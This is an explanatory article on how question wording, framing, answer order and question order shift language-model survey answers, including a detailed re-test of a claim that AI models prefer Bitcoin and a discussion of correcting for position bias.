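In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested models on the disease problem and three similar scenarios about a reserve fund, storm damage to equipment and a wildfire. They worded each scenario once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. They also let models read short information cards about the two options before choosing.

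| Model | Chose the safe option: gain wording | Chose the safe option: loss wording | Gap, no cards (points) | Gap, up to four cards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models leaned the same way as Tversky and Kahneman's students, whose gap was 50 points. The cards shrank the gap for most models, which suggests that wording has the most effect on short questions with little detail. However, most of the cards described drawbacks of the gamble, so some of the reduction may have come from giving the models good reasons to choose the safe option, whatever the wording.

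These are older models, and the researchers switched off Gemini's reasoning step. Reasoning seems to help with gambles like these. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, it found that conversational models responded to whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss, while reasoning models did not.

Reasoning before answering doesn't help as much when models give advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law, and stated the same probability as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. The seven models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The wording changed their recommendation in 32.4% of cases, including about a third of the cases for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering. This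 may be because a model can calculate that a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average, but can't use a similar calculation to decide whether someone should change careers.

Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" made up 0.63% of cases, and nearly all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" when the question mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. If a survey doesn't allow "uncertain" as an answer, some of these small shifts could become complete reversals.

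Models respond less like people when the change is to the form of a question. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), by Tjuatja and colleagues, tested nine models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on 2,578 pairs of questions, some based on the contrast between "forbid" and "allow". According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models generally did not respond to the changes as people do. Post-training made them less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to other changes.

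People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a bias called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that this shifts people's answers by around 10%. It tested models on 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found that in English they leaned towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* finds that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments on moral questions in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people did and had a yes–no bias that people lacked.

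A pollster can't apply a correction from human surveys to models. If a sponsor asks only whether a government should hold Bitcoin, a "no" may reflect the model's view of the policy or its tendency to say no. Asking the model in other runs whether the government should avoid holding Bitcoin would help to separate the two.

A model's answer also depends on the kind of request. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) asked models 50 public policy questions in three forms, as a request for advocacy, as a hypothetical and as a request for advice. When users asked for advocacy, every model argued for whichever side the user wanted. The models' own positions had much more influence in the hypothetical version, and the user's stated preference had even less effect in the advice version. The researchers suggest that higher stakes explain the difference, because advice concerns a real decision. If so, a survey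 built on imaginary scenarios may not predict what the same model would tell a customer.

### Why the words move a model

Any word in a model's input can affect its answer. When a word moves the answer in a particular direction, the most likely reason is that the word is more common in some kinds of writing than in others. Its presence makes those kinds of writing more relevant to predicting what comes next.

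A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this could be. Suppose that 90% of a model's training text about saving comes from general finance pages, where 5% of recommendations are for Bitcoin, and 10% comes from crypto pages, where 80% are. If the model reproduces this mixture, it will recommend Bitcoin 12.5% of the time:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125

Now suppose that "censorship resistance" is 20 times more common on the crypto pages. Once the phrase appears in the question, the weight on crypto pages rises from 10% to 69%:

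(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.69

The share of Bitcoin recommendations then rises to about 57%, even though the question doesn't mention Bitcoin or give the model any new information about money.

Real models do not look up pages and take averages, and post-training also changes their answers. But the calculation makes Gilliam's objection to "crypto-coded terms" more precise. A phrase's effect on the answer depends on how much more common it is in one camp's writing than in everyone else's. "Reliability" should hardly change the answer, since everyone who writes about money uses it.

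This explanation works for loaded terms and named criteria, but less obviously for gains and losses. Textbooks and articles have repeated the disease problem for decades, usually with the students' answers, so models may have learned the result. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that familiar problems may appear in training data and that they could not check whether any model had seen their exact scenarios. Zhang and colleagues wrote new scenarios, so memory is a less likely explanation for their results. Models may instead have learned people's general habit of writing cautiously about possible losses.

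### When a different answer is the right one

A defender of a sponsored survey could reply that good advice depends on circumstances. A financial adviser can recommend cash to someone with rent due on Friday and shares to someone thirty years from retirement without being inconsistent. A model that gave both people the same answer would look more stable in a table of results but give worse advice.

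Research on consistency can mistake a reasonable change of answer for a fault. Gu and colleagues asked models whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then described a self-driving car that could avoid five pedestrians by hitting either one or two other people. They treated any departure from the general principle as a deviation, but someone could reasonably accept one death to save five people and still hesitate at two. Across all their scenarios, the probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle shifted by 37 points on average, though some of that shift may be reasonable.

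If two versions of a question could both truthfully describe the same case at the same time, they differ only in wording, and the answer should not change. Otherwise they differ in some fact, and a different answer is justified only if that fact gives a good reason for it.

| Change in the question | Could both versions describe the same case? | How to read a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| "200 will be saved" to "400 will die" | Yes | The wording moved it |
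| "Not allow" to "forbid" | Yes, if both mean a legal ban | The wording moved it |
| "Assistance to the poor" to "welfare" | Disputed | It depends on which programmes people have in mind |
| New policy to existing policy | No | It may be justified if change is costly |
| One bystander to two | No | It may be justified |
| No criteria to a list of criteria | The options are the same, but the asker's stated aims differ | It applies to someone with those aims |

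The welfare example is disputed because "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not cover the same programs. Someone could support free school meals and count them as assistance to the poor but not as welfare. *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* examines this possibility.

The Waterloo study's headline result is also hard to judge because there can be good reasons to favour an existing policy. It may have cost money to set up, people may have planned around it, and its survival is some evidence that it works. Wynes accepts that favouring the status quo could be good in other areas, such as proven medical advice. Researchers could test whether such reasons explain the gap by stating in both versions of the question that adopting or repealing the policy costs nothing and that nobody has yet relied on it. If the models still backed existing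 policies twice as often, those reasons could not explain the gap.

Any such comparison also needs a baseline, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues ran each version three times on a subset of their scenarios and found that answers differed considerably more between the two wordings than between repeats of one wording. They also found that converting the probabilities to a standard form before the model answered cut changes of recommendation from 34.2% to 6.7%. Since the facts stayed the same, this suggests that most of the original changes came from wording.

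A model should take into account any criteria the user states. If a user says that they want money no government can block, recommending Bitcoin may be sensible, but the answer then describes what suits that user. Wu finds that Bitcoin's rank depends on framing, and where a framing changes the saver's needs, a change in rank may also be good advice. A sponsor who defends a result in this way has to include the circumstances in the claim. For example, "Models recommend Bitcoin to an online agent that wants to avoid depending on banks" may be true, but it is much narrower than "AI prefers Bitcoin".

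## The Bitcoin claim re-tested under eight framings

Wenbin Wu, of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, tested the Bitcoin claim independently in May 2026. Wu argues that before accepting the Bitcoin Policy Institute's finding, a regulator needs to know whether it comes from the prompt, the training data or something inside the models that an auditor could find and measure. The work had no outside funding, and Wu declares no competing interests.

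The test covered nine models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and two of Google's open-weight Gemma models. Each ranked the same eight instruments: US dollar cash, a bank deposit, a US Treasury bill (a short-term loan to the American government), gold, Bitcoin, Ethereum, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and residential property. In the basic framing, the models ranked them "from most to least reliable as money". The other seven framings kept the same instruments but changed the purpose or the situation.

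Each model answered ten times per framing at temperature 0, with the instruments listed in a new random order each time. At that setting, the answers differ mainly because the order changes, so they are closer to one answer checked against ten orderings than to ten separate judgements.

### Bitcoin's rank under each framing

| Framing | Bitcoin's mean rank (1 is best, 8 is worst) | Bitcoin in the top three | Bitcoin above the Treasury bill |
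|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Store of value | 5.38 | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Reliable money | 5.01 | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 | 57.8% | 90.0% |
| Portfolio diversifier | 3.10 | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| Investment return | 3.02 | 77.3% | 88.6% |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | 100% | 100% |

Each row is based on 87 to 90 usable rankings. If the rankings were random, Bitcoin would have a mean rank of 4.5 and be in the top three 37.5% of the time. Models ranked it well below that level as a reserve asset and far above that level for an autonomous agent. In the agent framing, its mean rank was 1.20 and it never ranked below third, so it must have come first in 80% to 90% of the rankings.

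Much of this variation is sensible because the framings describe people with different needs. Someone who faces capital controls, which are government limits on moving money abroad, has a good reason to want an asset they can transfer without a bank. A reserve asset has to hold its value and sell easily in large amounts, which favours Treasury bills. The changes in rank therefore don't show that the models are unreliable, but they do mean that Bitcoin has no single rank among kinds of money for a headline to report.

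The result for an autonomous agent needs more caution, because the list of instruments almost determines it. An online agent would struggle to hold gold, shares or a house, just as it would with banknotes or a bank account. Of the eight instruments, only Bitcoin and Ethereum are easy for a program to hold by itself. Wu left out stablecoins, which a program can also hold and which came second in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's survey. A model that ranked the instruments by what an agent can own would put Bitcoin first or second even if it had no particular preference for Bitcoin.

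The missing stablecoins probably also explain why the two studies' results differ on Bitcoin's uses. Bitcoin did far better for saving than for paying in the Institute's survey, but better as a medium of exchange than as a store of value in Wu's rankings. When models rank instruments for payments without stablecoins as an option, Bitcoin competes with gold, shares, houses and Treasury bills. Those assets are strong competitors for saving, but people don't use them for everyday purchases.

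The models largely agreed within the reliable-money framing. Eight of the nine ranked cash first on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked gold first. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.92. Huang and Diggans found, by contrast, that models agree very little about restaurants and flights. Economics textbooks give a fairly standard account of what makes good money, but there is no such account for restaurants.

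Grok 4.3 leads a set of expert tests on cryptocurrency, according to Wu, yet it gave Bitcoin an average rank of 4.6 as reliable money. It ranked Bitcoin first every time under the crisis and autonomous-agent framings. This is further evidence against the Institute's suggestion that better analysis leads models to converge on Bitcoin, since the same model reached both conclusions with the same knowledge.

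### Swapping the names and the attributes

A low or high rank could come from the word "Bitcoin", with all its associations, or from what the model believes about the asset. To separate the two, Wu described each instrument by eight yes-or-no attributes:

- legal tender
- government backing
- high liquidity, meaning that it sells quickly and easily
- a history of more than 50 years
- no counterparty
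- fixed or scarce supply
- decentralisation
- interest or another yield

Bitcoin's profile had two of these, fixed supply and decentralisation. The Treasury bill had government backing, liquidity, a long history and interest.

The experiment then changed the names and the attributes separately. In the baseline, models saw real names with the real attributes. A second version replaced the names with "Instrument 1" to "Instrument 8" and kept the attributes, so any change in rank had to come from removing the names. A third kept the real names but swapped the profiles of Bitcoin and the Treasury bill, so the model read that Bitcoin had government backing and paid interest. A fourth combined anonymous names with swapped profiles. Finally, Wu replaced "Bitcoin" with "Bitstone", an invented name, and kept Bitcoin's attributes. The question in every version was how reliable each instrument is as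 money.

Wu ran the whole experiment twice and reports each model's mean ranks for the second run. Averaged over the nine models, they come to:

| What the models saw | Bitcoin or its stand-in | Treasury bill or its stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Real names, real attributes | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Anonymous names, real attributes | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Real names, exchanged attributes | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Anonymous names, exchanged attributes | 3.2 | 5.1 |
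| "Bitstone" with Bitcoin's attributes | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Removing the names but keeping the attributes moved Bitcoin by less than half a place on average, and by less than one place for every model. When the unnamed stand-ins for Bitcoin and the Treasury bill swapped attributes, Bitcoin's stand-in rose about two places and the Treasury bill's fell about two. The Treasury bill also fell about two places when it kept its name but was given Bitcoin's attributes. Wu concludes that the ranking follows the attributes and that the name "contributes little".

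The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is too strong, because the name matters a good deal when it conflicts with the attributes. Bitcoin gained about two places from the Treasury bill's attributes when it was anonymous, but only about half a place when its real name was showing. The effect was clearest in Gemma 3 27B, which gave an anonymous instrument with the Treasury bill's attributes an average rank of 3.1. When the same attributes belonged to "Bitcoin", the rank was 7.6, worse than in the baseline. The model may not have believed the description, since Bitcoin does not have government backing.

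Claude Opus 4.7's results were different. Bitcoin's rank fell from 2.6 to 4.0 when it took on the Treasury bill's attributes, and it also fell by a full place when the names were hidden. This still fits the idea that attributes drive the ranking. Claude seems to have given more weight to a fixed supply than the other models did, which would also explain why it ranked gold first.

Another weakness of the anonymous versions is that a decentralised instrument with a fixed supply is easy to recognise. The models may have identified "Instrument 5" as Bitcoin and ranked it accordingly, in which case hiding the name would change little even if the name mattered. "Bitstone" has the same problem, since it shares Bitcoin's attributes and its first three letters.

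The Bitstone test also nearly repeats George Bishop's experiment with a fictitious law, with language models as the respondents. Seven of the nine models ranked Bitstone, a fictitious currency, above Ethereum. The format required a complete ranking of all eight instruments, so a model could not reply that it had never heard of Bitstone. Unlike Bishop's respondents, the models had a description to reason from, and they ranked Bitstone about where they ranked Bitcoin. A reader who saw only the table could not tell that one of the eight "preferences" concerned an invented currency.

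### Why nobody can say which attribute matters

The models gave better ranks to instruments with legal-tender status, government backing, liquidity and a long history, and worse ranks to those that were decentralised or had a fixed supply. The experiment can't establish that models dislike decentralisation, because the exchange between Bitcoin and the Treasury bill changed six attributes at once, and any one or combination of them could have moved the ranks.

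Comparing all eight instruments doesn't solve the problem either. The bank deposit and the Treasury bill have identical profiles, which leaves only seven different profiles from which to estimate the effects of eight attributes, so no statistical method can give each attribute its own effect. Only cash is legal tender, for example, so an effect of legal-tender status would look the same as an effect of anything else peculiar to cash. Separating them would require testing invented instruments with unusual combinations of attributes, such as a government-backed currency with a fixed supply. Wu acknowledges the limitation and describes the results as associations with whole bundles of attributes.

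Some of the coding is also open to dispute. Wu recorded Bitcoin as having a counterparty because many people hold it through an exchange, and calls this choice deliberately conservative. But models in the Institute's survey often cited the lack of a counterparty as a reason to choose Bitcoin. Wu also recorded Bitcoin as lacking high liquidity, although people trade it around the clock.

The choice of attributes is also slanted. Legal tender, government backing and a long history are the usual arguments for state money, just as censorship resistance and programmability are the usual arguments for crypto. But omitting volatility, which the Institute had told its models to consider, favors crypto. Anyone who accepts Gilliam's objection to the "crypto-coded" prompt should therefore be equally wary of treating a rank of fifth out of eight as the neutral result.

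### Ten-year holdings and the direct choice

In a further test, Wu gave 11 models three ranking questions: which instruments were reliable as money, which were trustworthy as a store of value, and which were best to hold for ten years. Each model answered each question five times. The list left out shares and property and added balances at PayPal and Alipay, two payment companies. These are Bitcoin's mean ranks for seven of the models:

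| Model | Reliable as money | Store of value | Hold for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Large | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Wu also asked each model five times to choose between Bitcoin and a Treasury bill. All 11 models chose the Treasury bill every time, including those that had ranked Bitcoin first as an asset to hold for ten years.

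These answers are compatible if the direct question asked which asset is more reliable as money. They would contradict each other if both questions had asked what to hold for ten years. Wu has not printed the wording of the direct question but describes it as a "monetary-reliability comparison", which puts it closer to the first ranking question than to the third. An investor can expect Bitcoin to gain more than Treasury bills over a decade and still consider it less reliable as money. The models' low ranks for Bitcoin as reliable money agree with their choice of the Treasury bill.

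The gap between "store of value" and "hold for ten years" is harder to explain, since both concern savings. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Bitcoin 5.4 on the first question and 1.0 on the second. Perhaps "store of value" implies keeping what one has, while "best to hold" implies a forecast about returns. The gap could also be relevant to the Institute's savings results, because its scenarios mentioned periods of 5 years and of 10 to 20 years. The match is only partial, though, because those scenarios asked about preserving value rather than about the best holding.

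Some figures from this test show how unstable a rank can be. Adding PayPal and Alipay could push Bitcoin down by at most two places if a model otherwise kept the same order. That could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 5.1 in the main experiment to 7.0 here on the question about reliable money. But Claude Opus 4.7 went from 2.6 to 6.6, so it must also have changed the order of the original instruments. Wu describes Claude as unremarkable on reliable money in the eight-framing test. The paper doesn't explain the change, but the most likely causes are differences in the prompts, perhaps including whether they listed attributes. DeepSeek R1's average of 5.0 for ten-year holding is also unreliable, because its five answers ranged from first to seventh place.

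### Changing a model's preference from the inside

Wu also looked for something inside a model that corresponds to Bitcoin and tested whether altering it would change the model's choices. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the main model's internal activity as a short list of features, each ideally matching one concept. Among thousands of features in Gemma 3 27B, one responded almost only to Bitcoin. It was active on all 45 test prompts about Bitcoin and weakly active on 3 of 50 other prompts.

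Researchers can amplify such a feature by adding its pattern to the model's activity while the model computes an answer, or suppress it by subtracting the pattern. Wu did both while the model divided a budget among nine instruments for 324 imaginary investors. The instruments this time included a stablecoin. The investors differed in risk tolerance, investment period, local inflation, access to banks and goals.

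| | Average share in Bitcoin | Investors given any Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Feature suppressed | 3.9% | 40.1% |
| Model unaltered | 8.5% | 56.2% |
| Feature amplified | 13.7% | 78.1% |

Amplifying the feature raised Bitcoin's share for 182 investors, lowered it for 14 and left it unchanged for 128. The total crypto share rose by only 1.3 percentage points, so most of the extra Bitcoin replaced other crypto. As a control, Wu amplified 50 randomly chosen features, and none affected Bitcoin's share as much.

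This is good evidence that the feature can influence a financial decision. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally decides because, as Wu notes, amplifying a feature can change an answer even if that feature plays little role in ordinary use. Wu also reports that Gemma 3 12B has a feature that responds selectively to Bitcoin, but amplifying it affected choices hardly more than amplifying random features. With the feature amplified in Gemma 3 27B, the model gave Bitcoin substantial space in four of ten written answers to requests for advice and never made it the top recommendation.

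The unaltered model's portfolios are at least as informative about what models prefer as the altered ones. Gemma gave Bitcoin slightly less than the 11.1% it would have received in an equal split among nine instruments, and it gave 44% of investors no Bitcoin. When a model can divide the money, a preference for Bitcoin may amount to a small holding. The Institute would have missed this because its coding rules classified a split answer by its largest part.

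### How far the audit answers the Institute

The two studies differ in too many ways for either to simply override the other. The Institute let models name any kind of money in free text, while Wu made them rank a fixed list. The options on a fixed list can affect how strongly a model prefers one of them to another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had twelve models choose between assets described by their expected return and risk. Adding an asset that was clearly worse than one already on offer could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, although the order of preference stayed relatively stable. If this carries over to money, leaving out stablecoins is unlikely to have reversed a lopsided result such as the Treasury bill's lead over Bitcoin as a reserve asset, but it could have changed closer results.

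The format also affects how large the agent effect looks. When Gemma 3 27B compared Bitcoin with seven other assets one at a time, Bitcoin was almost level with them under the agent framing and did best under the investment framing. But in the rankings by all nine models, Bitcoin did much better under the agent framing than under the investment framing.

The groups of models differ too. Anthropic's models raised Bitcoin's overall share in the Institute's survey, but only one of Wu's nine models is from Anthropic, so that one model can't explain the near-unanimous result in the agent framing. Nine is still a small group, and three of the nine are from Google.

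Wu's work also has a single author and only ten repetitions per framing (five in the 11-model test). The second run of the main experiment again ranked Bitcoin fifth of eight overall, but it reproduced the exact order of the instruments for only four of the nine models. Wu promises to release the prompts and tests with paraphrased wording alongside the data. Until then, outsiders can't check how closely the agent framing resembles the Institute's system prompt, or whether a different sentence about reserve assets would give the same rank. Small gaps, such as the one between 5.01 for reliable money and 5.38 for a store of value, are weak evidence of a real difference. A slight rewording is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 6.11 and 1.20.

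That gap refutes the broad claim in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's headline that AI models overwhelmingly prefer Bitcoin and other digital money to traditional currency. Eight of the nine models put dollar cash first when they were asked which instruments are reliable as money and were not given the role of an agent. The audit also undermines the Institute's description of its survey as a blank-slate experiment, because the agent role it used was one of the two framings most favourable to Bitcoin that Wu tried.

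The narrower finding that models tend to favour Bitcoin when they play an autonomous agent holds up, since Wu also found it with different models and a different response format. The audit doesn't contradict the Institute's finding that models choose stablecoins for payments, because it didn't offer stablecoins as an option to rank.

It is also unclear whether the agent role or the list of criteria in the Institute's prompt mattered more, because neither study tested the same models on the original prompt with only one of the two removed.

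## Answer options, their order and the missing neutral choice

The Bitcoin Policy Institute used open questions, which models answered in free text, while Wu used closed ones, which asked them to rank a fixed list. The format limits which answers can appear in the results. Stablecoins were not on Wu's list, so models could not choose them, whereas models in the Institute's survey were free to propose units of energy.

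### Open and closed questions

Most polls use closed questions for practical reasons rather than because they measure opinion better. According to Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, they took over because open answers were harder and more expensive to sort into categories. A judge model removes most of that expense, so open questions are practical for surveys of language models if the judge sorts the answers correctly. In a review of Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, Effortmark advises pollsters to start with open questions and test a lot. Pollsters can then use the answers to choose the options for a closed list.

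Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, compared several such design decisions in national surveys. Asking an open rather than a closed question could change how people's answers related to their education. Adding a middle option, or a filter for people with no opinion, mainly changed the overall percentages. This is often acceptable to a researcher comparing graduates with everyone else, because the change affects both groups. But a sponsor's headline figure is usually an overall percentage, such as "48% chose Bitcoin", so any such change affects it directly.

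### Why people pick the first option

The order of the options on a closed list also affects the answers. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) explained this by satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one. Someone reading down a list may stop at the first acceptable option, which gives options near the top an advantage, called a primacy effect. An advantage for the last options is called a recency effect.

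*An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement* used the 1984 General Social Survey to test whether the order of answer options affects which ones people choose. Respondents saw the same list of qualities that parents might value in a child, in different orders. Krosnick and Alwin found the primacy effect they had predicted, a tendency to choose options near the start of the list, and it was strongest among the less cognitively sophisticated respondents. The order also changed the correlations between items, but the broad values behind the answers stayed essentially the same.

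When people have no opinion and the question doesn't let them say so, some also pick the first or last option because of its position. Leaving out "don't know" can therefore create an order effect as well as false opinions, like those that Bishop's respondents gave about a fictitious law. Effortmark recommends offering "don't know" in any survey that seeks informed opinion.

### Position and label bias in models

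A language model processes the whole list of options and doesn't tire, so it has no obvious reason to settle for the first acceptable one. Its answers can still depend on an option's position or its label, such as "A" or "B". These two effects are easy to confuse because "A" nearly always comes first. To separate them, a surveyor has to change the labels while keeping the order, or the reverse.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) cites 2024 work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues as evidence that models' survey answers depend on question order, option labels and wording. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that Rupprecht and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to 18 models and altered the prompts in ten ways. Across 334,800 simulated interviews, almost all the models showed a recency effect, a tendency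 to choose options listed later.

Order effects are often small in more recent tests. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure from users, found that option order mostly made little difference. The main exception was GPT-5 Mini, which leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its verdict openly, but towards the last option by 23.3 points in yes–no questions and by 12.9 points in forced choices. A correction estimated for one question format could therefore push the result the wrong way in another.

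*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, June 2026) reported a test of 30 models. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Each model answered 960 prompts, and every question appeared with its options in both orders. The results below come from prompts that set no deadline.

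| Model | Chose the ten-year sum when it came first | Chose it when it came second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 100% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 92% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 100% | 92% | 96% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 took whichever option came second in 77% of the pairs. In the other 23% it chose the ten-year sum in both orders, and it never chose the earlier sum in both. A survey that reported only the overall figure would describe the model as mildly patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the middling averages for Haiku and Sonnet an artefact of position. The pairs suggest a slightly different reading for Haiku, that it had no settled choice on most prompts and a patient one on the rest.

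Other prompts stated a deadline. When it was one, two or five years away, only the six-month payment could arrive in time, so the order of the options should not have mattered. At these deadlines, Claude Opus 4.7 always gave the same answer in both orders, and GPT-5.4 did so in at least 94% of pairs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, was consistent in 6% of pairs at one and five years and in none at two years, but in 92% with no deadline and in all pairs at ten years. A surveyor who had tested this model for order effects only with no deadline, or only at ten years, would have wrongly concluded that it had none.

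### Correcting for the order of two options

If a question has only two options, a surveyor can ask it in both orders, estimate the order effect and remove it. Let p1 be the share of answers that choose option X when X comes first, and p2 the share that choose X when it comes second. The calculation uses the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Suppose that the preference for X contributes an amount u, and that coming first contributes an amount b. When X comes second, the other option gets the benefit of first place, so b counts against X:

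logit p1 = u + b

logit p2 = u − b

Adding the two equations cancels b, and subtracting one from the other cancels u:

u = (logit p1 + logit p2) / 2

b = (logit p1 − logit p2) / 2

Suppose a model chooses X in 90% of answers when X comes first and in 30% when it comes second. The logits are 2.20 and −0.85, so u is about 0.68 and b is about 1.52. Converting u back into a share gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.68), or 66%. For the same model, a sponsor who always listed X first would report 90%, and a rival who always listed it second would report 30%.

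The plain average of the two shares, 60%, is how often the model chooses X when the order is random, whereas the corrected figure estimates how often it would choose X if position had no effect. The difference is negligible when the order effect is small. In the table above, the corrected share is within a point of the overall share for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corrected share is 64% and the overall share is 55%, but b is almost four times as large as u, which is a good reason not to give either figure much weight.

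The method fails when a model always gives the same answer in one of the orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year sum 100% of the time when it came second, and the logit of 100% is infinite. Entering 99% instead would give a corrected share of 84%, while entering 99.9% would give 95%, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice. This problem is probably common. Kang measured the probabilities behind one small model's yes–no answers and found them close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. It is then better to report how often the model chose each option in both orders and how often its choice between them depended on their position.

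Temperature also affects the corrected share. For one-token answers, halving the temperature doubles both u and b. In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the corrected share from 66% to 79% without changing the model. The sign of u and its size relative to b would stay the same, so those are safer to compare between surveys.

The equations also assume that coming first helps both options equally. Longer lists have many more possible orders. Eight instruments can appear in 40,320 orders, so Wu drew a random sample of them. A surveyor can also rotate the list so that every option appears equally often in every position.

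### When one answer affects the next

The order of questions can also change the results. Kang recounts that in September 1997, Gallup asked half of its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then whether Al Gore was. The other half heard the questions in the opposite order. Clinton was rated honest by 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when comparing answers to the first question, but only 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

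Armstrong ran a controlled version of this test on 22 open-weight models, using six yes–no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess. Armstrong placed an answer to one question in the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked another question about the same subject. The two versions of each conversation differed only in whether the earlier answer was "Yes" or "No". This changed the probability of a "yes" to the next question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the other, a very small model.

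In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whether an earlier "yes" made another "yes" more likely depended on the system prompt. An earlier "yes" had this effect for 12% of the question pairs when the prompt asked for the answers of a survey respondent, and for 81% when Armstrong used a prompt for a helpful assistant instead. Some dependence between answers is reasonable, since a model that has called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the logical relation between two questions is the same under both prompts, so it can't explain why the figure changed.

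Armstrong also found that the earlier answer had its effect mostly through one shared direction in each model's internal activity. Removing that direction eliminated at least 83% of the effect, while removing a random one usually made little difference. However, Armstrong inserted the earlier answers instead of letting the models produce them, and turned off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 models. The effect could be weaker or stronger in an ordinary survey of larger models.

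It is not clear whether models are more sensitive to question order than people are. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that question order shifted estimates from four open-weight models but had no detectable effect on people's answers. The study did not directly test the difference between models and people. Surveys of models can avoid question-order effects by starting a new chat for every prompt, as Gu and colleagues recommend.

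### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

A question that forces the respondent to take a side can turn indifference into a preference. A dispute about whether GPT-4o values human lives unequally depends largely on this effect. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They asked every question with the outcomes in both orders and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times.

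They then fitted a utility to each outcome, meaning a number for how much the model values it. In their method, the utility of an outcome x varies around a mean μx with a spread σx, and the probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the means into a probability. Equal means give 50%, and a wide gap gives nearly 0% or 100%.

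To compare lives, the researchers varied both the country and the number of people, N. For each country they fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where a measures how much utility changes as N grows and b is the utility of one life. They then calculated the exchange rate between two countries by finding the numbers of lives with equal utility. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

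That ratio depends heavily on a. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a. If b differs by 0.5, the exchange rate is about 2.7 lives to one when a is 0.5, and nearly ten to one when a is 0.22. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference for one country or from choices that depend little on the number of lives.

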